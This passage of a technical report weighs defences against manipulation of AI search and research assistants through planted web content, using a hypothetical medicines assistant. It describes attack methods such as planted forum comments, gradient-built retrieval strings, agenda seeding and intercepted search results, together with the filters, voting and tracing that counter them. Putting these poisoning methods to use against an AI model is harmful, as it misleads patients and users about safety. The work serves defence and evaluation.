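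They may be right, but their measurements can't establish it, because the scale would miss a loss and a change of 0.04 could come from ordinary variation between runs. The drop from 12.5 sources to 10.2 is real, but losing two sources harms a report only if they contained something useful that the others lacked. Neither score measures whether the advice works. To test that, someone would have to show both versions to people who know the subject, without saying which was which. For example, people who have cancelled a cable contract could judge whether the steps would succeed, and pharmacists could judge the supplement reports.

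Subjects also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Co-STORM repeatedly retrieved 20 pages of user-generated content for questions about cancelling a Comcast contract, but none for questions about weight-loss supplements. Blocking such content could ruin reports on the first subject without affecting those on the second, and the average would barely change.

Co-STORM also ran no extra searches to replace the sources it had lost. An agent that replaced them might lose less, although some of the replacements would be writable too.

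### The case for open retrieval

Restricted retrieval can miss recent information, because nobody can list a source before it exists. An archive offers little to someone who wants to know what changed this week, however carefully its editors chose the contents. The Icelandic collection was weakest on the positions people were taking in the current debate, where it left 59% of questions unanswered. A live allowlist that includes a regulator's site will carry the official warning about a contaminated batch of capsules, but the first reports may come from outside the list, such as from patients or a local newspaper.

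Patients also know things that leaflets leave out, such as how a medicine tastes to a child or which side effect made people stop taking it. Doctors have recorded more than 200 symptoms of long COVID but have no standard test for it, and their guidance relies largely on consensus. Many of these patients would learn very little from a collection limited to official documents.

Small publishers gain more from open AI search than from ordinary search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines shared only 38% of their domains with traditional ones and drew on sites more evenly. The median site that Google returned ranked 746th in the world by popularity, while Gemini's ranked 3,805th and Copilot's 3,912th. ChatGPT was the exception, at 713th. Unpopular sites aren't necessarily good, but a pharmacist's useful page with few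 readers has some chance of appearing in an open search, whereas a list of 100 permitted domains would probably leave it out.

Restricted retrieval can also serve speakers of small languages poorly. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, and a list of authoritative sites tends to fill up with foreign institutions, so an Icelander may get an answer that cites pages they can't read. But open retrieval is also riskier for these speakers, because small languages have more data voids.

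Perhaps the best argument for openness is that official sources make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found false content even on authoritative medical sites, including that of UCLA Health, an American hospital group. If a regulator's leaflet gives the wrong dose, a restricted assistant will repeat it, with a citation, to everyone who asks. If a pharmacist notices the mistake and publishes a correction outside the collection, the assistant can't retrieve it.

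### The case for restriction

When a restricted assistant gives a wrong answer, someone can find the source passage, see who approved it and correct it for every later user. The operator of an open assistant is responsible for pages that nobody in the organisation has read, and those pages may have changed by the time anyone complains. This difference matters to a health service that must explain an injury to a patient's family.

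Restricting retrieval also leaves attackers fewer ways to plant content, and the remaining ways take more money or effort than creating a forum account. This matters most for commercial manipulation, because a seller who makes a few dollars a bottle will usually give up when manipulation becomes more expensive.

Open search also doesn't deliver everything its defenders promise, because a patient's or dissenting pharmacist's account still has to rank high enough to be retrieved. Across its 287 web answers, the Icelandic service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. It relied heavily on Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to the EU, which reviewers flagged more than any other outlet. When the team ran the same questions within days of that run, using a near-identical prompt and a different output format, the service cited RÚV 50 times and Útvarp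 Saga ten times. An operator can't claim that open search represents the public if such small changes can decide which sources are cited.

Communities do not always correct themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia, and nobody exposed them for over a decade. They also cite research finding that well-organised Reddit communities moderated false information much more than others, some of which kept upvoting it. This suggests that, where the search tool permits it, choosing particular communities is better than admitting or blocking a whole platform.

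Editors can bring some of the benefits of open retrieval into a restricted system. A health service could collect patients' accounts, check them for planted claims and store them under their own label. Its staff could also search the open web each week for challenges to its approved documents. The pharmacist's complaint about the wrong dose would then reach someone who could check it with the regulator, whereas an open assistant might show the complaint beside the leaflet and leave a patient to choose. This arrangement adds delay, and it fails if the staff defer to the regulator too.

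### Who chooses the list?

Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists because such lists concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains them. Their own trusted list illustrates the problem. It came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from language models. The list named EU institutions, Icelandic ministries and several foreign news outlets, but not RÚV, which the Icelandic public rates as the most politically independent outlet. It did include the site of the European Movement in Ireland, although one reviewer flagged a page as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

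The model could cite other sites, so the omission did little damage. If the operator had enforced the list, the model could not have cited the national broadcaster during a national referendum. Probably nobody intended that, and nobody outside the project would have known, because readers can't notice that a source is missing if they didn't expect it.

Subject specialists should choose the sources under written criteria, and anyone with a financial or political interest should declare it and stay out of the decision. For the medicines assistant, two pharmacists, a doctor and a patient representative might choose the sources. The health service's press office shouldn't have a vote, since it has an interest in excluding the service's critics. Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funded Evrópuvefur, and Einarsson and colleagues state that the ministry had no role in their evaluation. A public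 body should likewise be able to state that its funders had no role in choosing its list of sources.

An excluded source can't appeal unless it knows it is excluded, so the operator should publish the list, the criteria and a contact address. Publishing the list tells attackers which sites to target, but they could learn most of that from the assistant's citations. When a publisher appeals, someone who didn't make the original decision should reply within a fixed time and give reasons. Appealing also has to be cheap, because a pharmacist with a blog doesn't have the lawyers or the European Commission's backing that publishers had when they fought Google over its demotions.

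The appeal can include a test in which the operator adds the source to a private copy of the assistant, runs the questions the source is supposed to answer, and has a specialist compare the results. If the pharmacist's blog correctly answers six questions that no approved source covers, the operator can admit the pages with those answers without approving the whole site. Readers should also be able to propose sources, because the person who got no answer is often the first to notice a gap.

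Einarsson and colleagues suggest giving readers more of the choice by letting them pick the kinds of source before asking. That could suit a pharmacist or a journalist, but someone anxious about a blood thinner is unlikely to know which kinds to pick.

### A decision procedure

Operators should choose between open and restricted retrieval separately for each subject, because one assistant can handle questions with quite different risks. For each subject, they can consider four issues in order.

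The operator compares the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from no answer. The operator starts with restricted retrieval if a wrong answer could injure someone and a refusal would send them to a person who can help, and with the open web if a mistake would do little harm and anyone else is unlikely to help.

If the facts change faster than staff can update a local collection, the operator should first try live search on approved sites. Open search is necessary only when new facts tend to come from sources nobody could have listed in advance.

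**Data voids.** To check a subject for a data void, the operator runs a sample of real questions through an open search and looks at who wrote the results. If they come from several independent and competent sources, the operator has reason to extend the list or open the search for that subject. If they come only from sellers and unknown authors, the assistant should decline to answer. The tiered design is then unsuitable for that subject because it would fall back on the open web.

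**Human checking.** Human checking can justify a more open design, but only if the checker knows the subject, opens the cited pages and sees each answer before anyone acts on it. The Icelandic reviewers earned about €10.45 per answer. At that rate, checking the medicines assistant's 500 supplement answers would cost about €5,200 a month, and checking all 10,000 answers would cost €104,500. Pharmacists would charge more than students, and patients would have to wait for their answers to be checked.

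Applied to the medicines assistant, the procedure might give these results:

| Kind of question | Harm if wrong | Speed of change | Data voids | Checker | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between prescription medicines | Severe | Slow, with sudden warnings | Rare | None | Local collection, plus live search of the regulator's warnings |
| Supplements taken with medicines | Severe | Slow | Common | None | Approved sources only, otherwise refer to a pharmacist |
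| Which pharmacies have a medicine in stock | Usually mild | Daily | Some | None | Live search of approved pharmacies and suppliers |
| A pharmacist's research on a new supplement | Limited by the check | Varies | Common | The pharmacist | Open web, with the publisher named beside each claim |

Two rows involve the same supplement but have opposite retrieval designs, because in the last row a pharmacist reads the sources before a patient hears the conclusion.

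### Putting numbers on the medicines assistant

In the Cornell supplement test, the planted compound appeared in 10% of reports. At that rate, an open assistant would give 50 tainted answers a month to its 500 supplement questions. Audits of the Zanzibar collection found coverage gaps of 3.5% by the lenient standard and 10.6% by the strict one. If the medicines assistant had the same gaps and declined every question it couldn't cover, it would leave 350 to 1,060 of its 10,000 monthly questions unanswered.

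These rates come from a research agent that answered questions from Reddit, with the planted text already in place, and from a collection on maternal health. A health service can't infer its own rates from either one, so they only illustrate how the calculation works.

The two harms aren't equal either. Someone who reads a tainted answer might take an unknown compound with a blood thinner. Someone who gets no answer might only have to phone a pharmacist, though at night, with nobody to phone, the delay could also be dangerous. Suppose that one tainted answer does as much harm as k unanswered questions. Restriction then does less harm overall if:

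k > unanswered questions / tainted answers

With the borrowed figures, the threshold is 350/50 = 7 for the lenient standard and 1,060/50, or about 21, for the strict one. A pharmacist could reasonably consider a dangerous supplement recommendation more than 21 times as bad as a referral, but that would be much harder to argue for a recommendation of the wrong brand of vitamin C.

The threshold also depends on how often attacks occur. If planted text were in place for only a tenth of the supplement questions it could affect, there would be five tainted answers a month, and the threshold would rise to between 70 and 212. An operator that sees no sign of attacks has a weaker case for restriction on this ground, although attacks may begin once the assistant becomes popular.

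Restricting retrieval only for supplement questions is much easier to justify than applying a single rule to the whole assistant. In the earlier invented example, approved sources covered 60% of the supplement questions, which leaves 200 unanswered. The threshold then becomes 200/50 = 4, and the other 9,500 questions are unaffected.

Restriction gives up even fewer than 200 good answers, because an open search wouldn't answer all 200 questions well. In the Japanese test, the Google chatbot with GPT-4 answered ten of the 31 questions that the vetted site didn't cover without hallucinating, gave bad answers to six, and didn't answer 15. At those rates, opening the search for the 200 questions would produce about 65 acceptable answers, 39 bad ones and 97 refusals, even without an attacker. A current model would probably do better, but an operator should measure this before counting every unanswered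 question as a loss.

However, people who get no answer still want one. If half of those 200 people then asked an open chatbot with the same 10% rate, ten of them would see the planted compound without the health service knowing. Restriction would then prevent only 40 of the 50 tainted answers. A refusal that includes an on-duty pharmacist's phone number should keep more people away from the open chatbot than one that only says the assistant can't help.

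## Filtering and combining sources when retrieval stays open

A pharmacist researching a new supplement needs to search the open web, which includes planted pages. Even after a search engine has indexed a planted page, software can make it harder to retrieve, screen it out before the model reads it, or limit how much any one page can change the answer.

### Defences inside the retriever

A passage built to fool a dense retriever usually depends on a small part of its text, such as a string of odd tokens or a copy of the question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences that exploit this dependence.

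RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, say five, and computes a vector for each fragment. It then averages the vectors in every possible group of three, which gives ten averages per document, and runs ten searches, one per group. It keeps the documents that appear in the most searches.

Suppose an attacker's string runs across two of the five fragments. Three of the ten groups contain both bad fragments, six contain one, and one contains neither. If the software joined the text of each group before computing its vector, the string could dominate nine of the ten searches. Averaging the fragments' separate vectors dilutes the string. If one bad fragment in three is too weak to matter, the string dominates only the three searches whose groups contain both, and the document loses the vote. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume in their proof that one bad fragment is too weak, and they rely on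 experiments to support that assumption.

RAGMask hides a short stretch of a retrieved document, recomputes the document's similarity to the question, and repeats this along the whole text. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set margin, RAGMask deletes that stretch and ranks the document again using the remaining text.

To test RAGPart and RAGMask, the team altered irrelevant documents to rank for chosen questions, using four retrievers and two collections. In the strongest attack, a trained language model reworded the document so that it still read normally. Without a defence, this attack succeeded on 70% to 95% of questions. RAGPart cut that to between 3% and 14%, and RAGMask to between 4% and 8%.

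The defences also hurt ordinary searches, by more than the paper's summary suggests. Averaged over the retrievers and collections, the share of questions for which the search found at least one relevant document fell from 66% to 44% with RAGPart and to 52% with RAGMask. The RAGMask figure may overstate the loss, because the team used different settings to measure its effect on ordinary searches and its protection against attacks. In a test on the financial collection that used the same settings for both, RAGMask lowered the share from 74% to 66% and the attack's success rate from 95% to 7%. Even an eight-point loss would leave about 40 more of the medicines assistant's 500 monthly supplement questions without a relevant passage, whether or not anyone was attacking it.

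Neither defence can stop a false page on the right subject. A page that puts Mount Everest in Spain is as relevant to a question about Everest's location as a correct page, and Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that a retriever can't tell them apart. The seller's page is about the capsule, so it would pass too. Both defences also require control of the retriever, which an operator that buys web search doesn't have.

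### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated tokens has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can drop any text above a threshold.

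This catches many garbled passages. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, ordinary documents scored 143, while documents with gradient-built strings scored 989 when the target was Contriever and 5,726 when it was ANCE. But documents with strings built against a third retriever scored only 113. Documents that contained a copy of the question scored 119, and the reworded documents scored 74, about half the normal figure.

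Zhang and colleagues had the same trouble with their planted comments. They added planted text to 300 real snippets of user-generated content and compared them with 300 clean snippets of the same length. They measured AUROC, the chance that a filter rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The best of three perplexity-based methods reached 0.675, and only by treating fluent text as suspicious. The planted text was more fluent than what people had written, so a standard filter would have kept the advertisement and removed the genuine comments. Reversing the filter would be no better for a health service, since regulators and hospitals also publish fluent prose.

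### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can look for persuasion instead of odd wording. In GEO-BENCH, Nimase and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether each product description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The AUROC was at least 0.70 for every method that meaningfully changed products' rankings.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working filter has to use one. The team set the judge to flag 6% of unedited descriptions, then measured how much of each method's rank gain remained after filtering.

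| Method | AUROC | Edits flagged | Rank gain before filter | Rank gain after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Branching search, Llama 8B writing the text | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| Branching search, Qwen 14B writing the text | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 |

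The judge detected the combined rewrite with an AUROC of 0.91, but the rewrite kept 86% of its gain because most of the edits the judge flagged hadn't promoted the product anyway. A simple list of promotional words caught 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of the rewrites that added statistics. Using the judge and the word list together caught more, but also flagged 10% of honest descriptions. Thresholds also didn't transfer well between product collections. One that the team set to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four collections flagged 43% in the fifth.

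Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, gave their judge a more specific task. GPT-4o-mini scores each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that run down rivals, and reasoning that leads the reader step by step to a verdict. The system takes a weighted average of the scores, but if the highest score, m, is at least 0.65, the text's overall score can't be lower than:

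0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

Anything that reaches 0.55 moves to the bottom of the ranking. A highest score of 0.7 gives 0.53, which passes, but 0.8 gives 0.59, which doesn't. A single strong device is therefore enough to trigger a flag, and the operator can tell the seller which device it was.

The team tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts built with CORE, the method that lifted last-placed products to first. It caught 89.6% of the texts that imitated a shopper's reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. In a smaller test, paraphrasing every listing before ranking was nearly as effective, but it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

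On web pages, which are closer to what a medicines assistant reads, the judge caught only 50% of one kind and 77% of the other. It also caught one of 120 texts that listed every imaginable use and user for a product without arguing for it. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which uses the system commercially. One model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

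GEO Defender, from Li and colleagues, targets pages that keep their facts and change only their presentation. Its re-ranker trains on pairs of pages and learns to rank both the original version of a page and other honest pages above the rewritten one. A model then compares successful and failed answers and writes notes on how to use sources, which the answering model receives with each question.

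The test covered 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. Without a defence, an average of 50.3% of answers across five recent models used the rewritten page as a source. GEO Defender cut this to 6.2%. A perplexity filter reduced it only to 50.0%, and a plain warning about manipulated sources reduced it to 47.0%. The warning had more effect on GPT-5.5, but it also made that model use fewer ordinary pages.

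The 6.2% result also has drawbacks. The rewritten page still contains the facts of the original, which would presumably have deserved a place in some answers, so a defence that nearly bans the page does more than cancel an unfair advantage. The re-ranker also learns to mark down a style of writing, which could lower the ranking of the hospital's page on herbal interactions too.

### Why the results seem to clash

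Zhang and colleagues conclude that lightweight filters don't reliably find planted text, while Yu and colleagues report catching about 90% of attacks or more. Both groups agree that perplexity is a poor detector, and it caught only 3% to 5% of the attacks in the SCI-Defense tests. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls a language-model judge would need, but didn't measure its accuracy. Judging every retrieved page would take between 5.9 and 28.4 extra calls per question, or 33% to 61% more than the research agents already make. Judging only user-generated content would add 7% to 11%.

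The papers disagree partly because they describe similar results differently. The Cornell paper treats an AUROC of 0.675 as failure, while GEO-BENCH treats 0.72 as separation from clean text. Either score would be a poor basis for deleting pages.

Length matters more. The Cornell attacker added about 13 words to a snippet, whereas the median attack text in the SCI-Defense tests ran to 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest texts. A filter that only counted characters reached an AUROC of 0.988 in those tests, so Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of honest texts. The character count then did no better than guessing, while the judge still scored 0.82 to 0.96, so it was detecting more than length. Shortening also reduced the share of attacks that reached the top three from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. The judge, at its normal threshold, stopped few of these, leaving the share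 at 15% to 19%.

The setting also affects what looks suspicious. One more recommendation doesn't stand out on a forum where people recommend restaurants, but a product listing that disparages named competitors does.

The filters had different false-alarm limits and were designed to detect different things. GEO-BENCH's judge flagged 74% of descriptions with added statistics when allowed to flag 6% of honest ones. SCI-Defense flagged only 2.7% of similar rewrites at its stricter threshold, because made-up numbers aren't among the five devices it detects.

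The most likely attack on the medicines assistant is a sentence or two on a page it already retrieves, similar to the Cornell case. An operator shouldn't expect SCI-Defense's 90% figure to hold against such an attack without testing it on texts of that length.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an excellent filter raises mostly false alarms when planted pages are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is planted, and a filter catches 95% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 pages, 100 are planted and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest pages. The share of alarms that are right is:

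95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

The medicines assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and reads five passages for each, or 50,000 passages in total. At those rates, the filter would raise about 547 alarms a month, of which about 500 would be false. If a pharmacist needed five minutes to check each alarm, the checks would take about 46 hours a month.

Dropping every flagged passage automatically does less harm, since the assistant would lose only about one honest passage in 100. That may be acceptable for most questions, but not if the filter tends to drop warnings. For example, a pharmacist's page with an urgent tone and several official endorsements has features that SCI-Defense's judge looks for.

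The operator can raise the share of alarms that are correct by screening only where attacks are likely. If all 50 planted passages are among the 2,500 retrieved for the 500 supplement questions, they make up 2% of that set. The same filter would raise about 72 alarms on those passages, and two-thirds of them would be correct.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits the effect of a planted passage without needing to identify it. The model answers the question from each passage separately. Software then combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that enough of them share, and the model writes a final answer from those. A planted passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it, and it can't make the model ignore the other passages because the model never sees them together.

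For questions that meet the method's conditions, the final answer is mathematically guaranteed to stay right whatever the attacker writes, as long as no more than a set number of the retrieved passages are planted. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider the conditions unrealistic. Each honest passage must be enough to answer the question by itself, and the search must return plenty of such passages. The method also needs one model call per passage before the combining step.

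A simple majority vote illustrates how much depends on those conditions. Suppose the search returns ten passages, p of them planted, and a share r of the honest ones contain the right answer. The others give no answer, and all the planted passages give the same false one. The right answer wins if:

r × (10 − p) > p

In the study by Kim and colleagues, only 22% of the retrieved medical passages were relevant, so the last column uses r = 0.22.

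| Planted passages | Right and wrong votes if every honest passage answers | Right and wrong votes if 22% of honest passages answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 7 to 3 | About 1.5 to 3 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | About 1 to 6 |

The vote withstands up to four planted passages when every honest passage answers the question, but only one on average when only 22% of them do. Honest passages that don't answer don't help, so an operator who reads the guarantee as "safe unless most passages are planted" could be badly wrong.

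Answering from each page separately also fails when the evidence is split across two pages. One page might list the capsule's main herb, and another might warn that the herb interacts with blood thinners without mentioning the capsule. A model can connect the warning to the capsule only if it reads the pages together. If it reads them one at a time, the vote would discard the warning even with no attacker involved.

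### Choosing documents that agree

ReliabilityRAG, a later method designed for web search, checks whether the retrieved documents contradict one another. It then looks for the largest set without contradictions and answers from that set. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

Suppose planted pages say the capsule is safe with blood thinners and all the honest pages say it isn't. With one planted page among ten, the method keeps the nine honest pages, and with three, it keeps the seven honest ones. With six, the planted pages form the largest consistent set, so the method discards the honest ones. With five of each, the search ranking determines which set the method keeps.

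Finding the largest consistent set becomes slow when there are many documents. A second version of ReliabilityRAG therefore draws repeated small samples, picking higher-ranked documents more often, and combines the results. For example, if the sampling weight fell from 10 for the first result to 1 for the tenth, four honest pages in the top four places would have 34 of the total weight of 55, so they could outvote six planted pages below them. If the six planted pages ranked highest, they would have 45, and the honest pages would have almost no chance of outvoting them.

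ReliabilityRAG's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of documents, that honest documents rarely contradict each other and that the software recognises contradictions correctly. Preferring highly ranked documents helps only if attackers find it hard to reach high ranks. Honest medical documents also disagree. For example, the two WHO documents in the Zanzibar collection differed on when active labour begins. The method would drop one of them, though a clinician might need to see both.

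### When agreement proves nothing

Voting and consistency checks both fail in a data void. If a parent asks about Ulvexa and the seller wrote all ten pages that the search finds, the vote is unanimous and no page contradicts another, so the answer would look unusually well supported. The guarantees don't apply, because they hold only if honest passages exist.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when sources copy one another. If six of ten health sites publish the seller's press release, the false claim wins by six votes to four. If the software can recognise the copies, it can count each origin once, as in source vetting, and the false claim then loses by four votes to one.

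A consistency check won't catch omissions. The seller's page that leaves out blood thinners is truthful and doesn't contradict other sources, so the check wouldn't remove it. It would miss the invented criterion in agenda seeding for the same reason. RobustRAG should do better against agenda seeding, because the model reads each review separately and can't apply a criterion from one page to another. Most of the honest reviews would still recommend the best product.

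An operator can add a rule that the assistant must decline to answer unless at least two origins, neither connected with the seller, support a claim about safety. In a data void, this would turn a confident false answer into a refusal. It would also block some true answers found in only one good source, so a regulator's leaflet should be enough by itself.

### Checking and tracing the answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports by measuring how similar the reports were to each other. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857 between a successfully manipulated report and a clean report on the same question, and 0.723 between clean reports on different questions within the same topic. By this measure, manipulating a report changed it less than changing the question did, so the manipulated reports did not stand out.

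That baseline was generous, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on one question would have been fairer. The practical conclusion probably still holds, because one added recommendation barely changes a report of about 550 words, and an operator wouldn't have a guaranteed clean version for comparison. A narrower check may be more useful, such as looking up every product name from an answer in an official register. This would catch a compound that doesn't exist but not a false claim about a real one.

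Tracing methods look for the documents that pushed the model towards its answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which does this before the model replies. For each token in a retrieved passage, TRACE calculates how strongly a small change in that token's vector would affect the probability of the model beginning its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It then selects the most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase is influential in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that word or phrase as the target, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across passages.

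The team tested TRACE on attacks from PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. On three small models with balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks and identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer in 81% of cases. It also raised an alarm on 13% of clean questions, which would be about 1,300 false alarms a month for the medicines assistant.

TRACE treats agreement between sources as a warning sign, whereas voting treats it as evidence of truth. TRACE's false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer. Neither approach can distinguish sources that agree because their authors checked the same fact from sources that agree because one person wrote them all. If an attacker planted only one passage, TRACE would also have no repeated phrase to detect.

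RAGForensics, an earlier method, starts after someone has reported a wrong answer and uses a language model to find the retrieved texts that led to it. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison and found that it detected 85% to 99% of the attacks, compared with 95% to 100% for TRACE at its most sensitive setting. RAGForensics was also slower, but speed matters less once someone is investigating the answer. Starting from a complaint also removes much of the base-rate problem, since someone already has reason to think the answer is wrong.

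TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services don't provide. An operator that uses such a service can instead trace an answer by deleting passages from its saved input and rerunning the question. If the claim that the capsule is safe disappears when the third passage is missing, that passage is the likely source. The operator should repeat each run a few times.

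Deleting one passage at a time fails if two passages carry the same claim, since either one can support it alone. In that case, the operator should have the model answer from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, and list the passages whose answers contain the claim. If no answer contains it, the claim may have come from the model's memory or from combining passages. If several do, the operator should check who wrote each passage before removing any, because a pharmacist's page may be quoting the seller's claim to correct it.

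## Testing and monitoring a system against manipulation

Tracing a bad answer after a complaint is too late to help someone who has already acted on it. An operator can find many weaknesses before launch through adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to mislead the system with content made for that purpose and adapt to its defences. The testers need a private copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions, search tool and filters as the public one.

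### The test plan

The operator starts by writing down what the attacker can do, because an assistant that resists one attacker may fail against another. For the medicines assistant, the list might look like this:

| Attacker's access | What the testers change | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Can post on a forum | A sentence or two on a page the search already returns | Moderators leave the post up |
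| Owns websites | One new page, or three that seem unconnected | The pages rank high enough |
| Can insert search results, for instance through advertising | One entry in every search | The search supplier doesn't remove it |
| Can write to the collection | One document in the private copy | The document passes the import checks |

Luo and colleagues recommend also stating what the attacker knows, since an attack that needs the user's exact question is much less practical than one that needs only the subject. The number of pages the attacker can alter matters too. When Zhang and colleagues altered the three forum or video pages that Co-STORM retrieved most often, instead of only the top one, the share of reports naming the planted product rose from 31% to 41%.

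The testers then choose questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about a blood thinner, a pregnancy or a child belongs in the test even if few people ask it. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so the operator also needs a random sample of questions from each subject to estimate monthly rates. Whoever writes the planted text should see only some of the test questions. In the Cornell experiments, the model that wrote the text was given 80% of the questions on each topic, which is still an advantage over a real attacker, who has to guess them.

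Before planting anything, the testers run each question several times and record the answers, sources and refusals. They also check that nobody already uses their invented names. Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search services about each invented subject and required that fewer than 5% give a substantive answer, so even one such answer would have ruled the subject out.

Next, the testers add the planted text and repeat the questions, changing as little else as possible. Luo and colleagues reused the agent's earlier output up to the point where it first encountered a planted page. This removed some of the random variation between runs with and without the attack.

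The testers count four results separately:

| Result | When to count it |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The search returns the planted text to the system |
| Citation | The answer cites the page that contains it |
| Mention | The answer repeats the planted name or claim |
| Endorsement | The answer recommends the product or accepts the claim |

In the Cornell supplement test, the agent's notes cited the altered page in 97 of the 99 exposed runs, but only 46 reports named the invented compound. Software can count exposures, citations and mentions by searching for addresses and distinctive phrases. Deciding whether an answer endorses the compound takes judgment, because an answer that says "I can't find any evidence that this compound exists" also mentions it.

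The last step is to run the honest questions again with each defence on and no planted content. Luo and colleagues did this when they tested defences against agenda seeding, the attack in which someone invents a criterion for comparing products. One defence was an instruction telling the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust criteria that only a few of them used. The table combines results for two models.

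| Result | No defence | Instruction to cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Best product chosen, no attack | 100% | 86.2% |
| Best product chosen, under attack | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Attacker's product chosen, under attack | 20.0% | 8.8% |

If attackers reached a tenth of all questions, the instruction would reduce the attacker's wins from 2.0% to 0.9% of answers, but it would also reduce correct choices from 97.3% to 84.2%. Most of that loss came from reports that made no choice. A tester who looked only at the last row would miss the loss and call the instruction a success. This is a bad trade for someone buying a power station, though it may be a good one for a question about drug safety, where a report that makes no choice sends the person to a pharmacist.

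### Altering search results in private

Testers can avoid publishing false medical claims by using GEOSTORM, a program Zhang and colleagues wrote to intercept search results before they reach the agent. The agent's queries still go to the real search engine. GEOSTORM compares the address of each result with a list of target pages, which can include a whole forum. If an address matches, the program adds the planted text to the end of that result. It passes all other results on unchanged.

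This gives a realistic exposure rate for comments on existing pages, because the testers can't force the search to return the target. But it puts the text low on the page. A real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up the thread, so the testers should try the top of the page too.

An operator that copies this method has to alter both the search result and the full page. If it changes only the snippet and the assistant opens the page, the assistant reads the unaltered version and the attack looks weaker than it is. The Cornell agents mostly saw only snippets from Reddit because Reddit blocked them from opening its pages.

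GEOSTORM can't show whether a new website would rank in search results. In their 13-model test, Chen and colleagues assumed that it would, and their software answered the agent's first search from saved results that already contained the planted pages. An operator therefore can't use this method to measure how often an agent would be exposed to such pages.

Both methods require control over the connection to the search engine. When a supplier runs the search inside its own service, as OpenAI and Google do for their research agents, an outsider can't intercept the results. The operator can ask the supplier to run the test. It can also connect the model to a different search tool, but then it would be testing a different system.

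An operator should keep the texts it plants for testing out of the live collection, where a forgotten one would become a real attack. As a similar precaution, Chen and colleagues published their code and scores but release the full attack documents only on request, to people who agree not to use them on the live web.

### What a live test adds

A private test leaves out the obstacles between posting a comment and having a search return it, such as moderation and indexing delays. It also can't show whether the page keeps its rank over the following months.

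Live tests with harmless markers, like the Fudan team's, can fill some of the gap. The team asked its questions during the same part of each day, with memory switched off where possible. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over days three to five. Alibaba's Qwen never cited the concept but cited posts on the other two subjects on the first day. A single check on day two would have led to the wrong conclusion about several services.

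The Cornell team rejected live tests on ethical grounds, because real people may read the posts and AI services may keep citing them after deletion. Using harmless topics, as the Fudan team did, reduces the possible harm, but the results may not apply to medicine.

A health service could measure part of the delay without publishing anything false. It could add an unusual but accurate sentence to one of its own pages and ask the system a related question every day until the sentence influences an answer. It could then remove the sentence and time how long it continues to influence answers. This measures indexing and deletion on a well-established site, but a stranger's forum post might enter the index more slowly or never.

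### How a good score can mislead

A defence often does well against the attacks its designers had in mind. Luo and colleagues devised provenance tagging, in which the agent tracks terms that only one site has mentioned. If it searches for such a term, it labels the pages it finds and mustn't base its conclusion on them alone. This reduced the attacker's wins from 20.0% to 15.0% of reports. When the team let the attacker mention its invented criterion on a second site, the defence reduced wins only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

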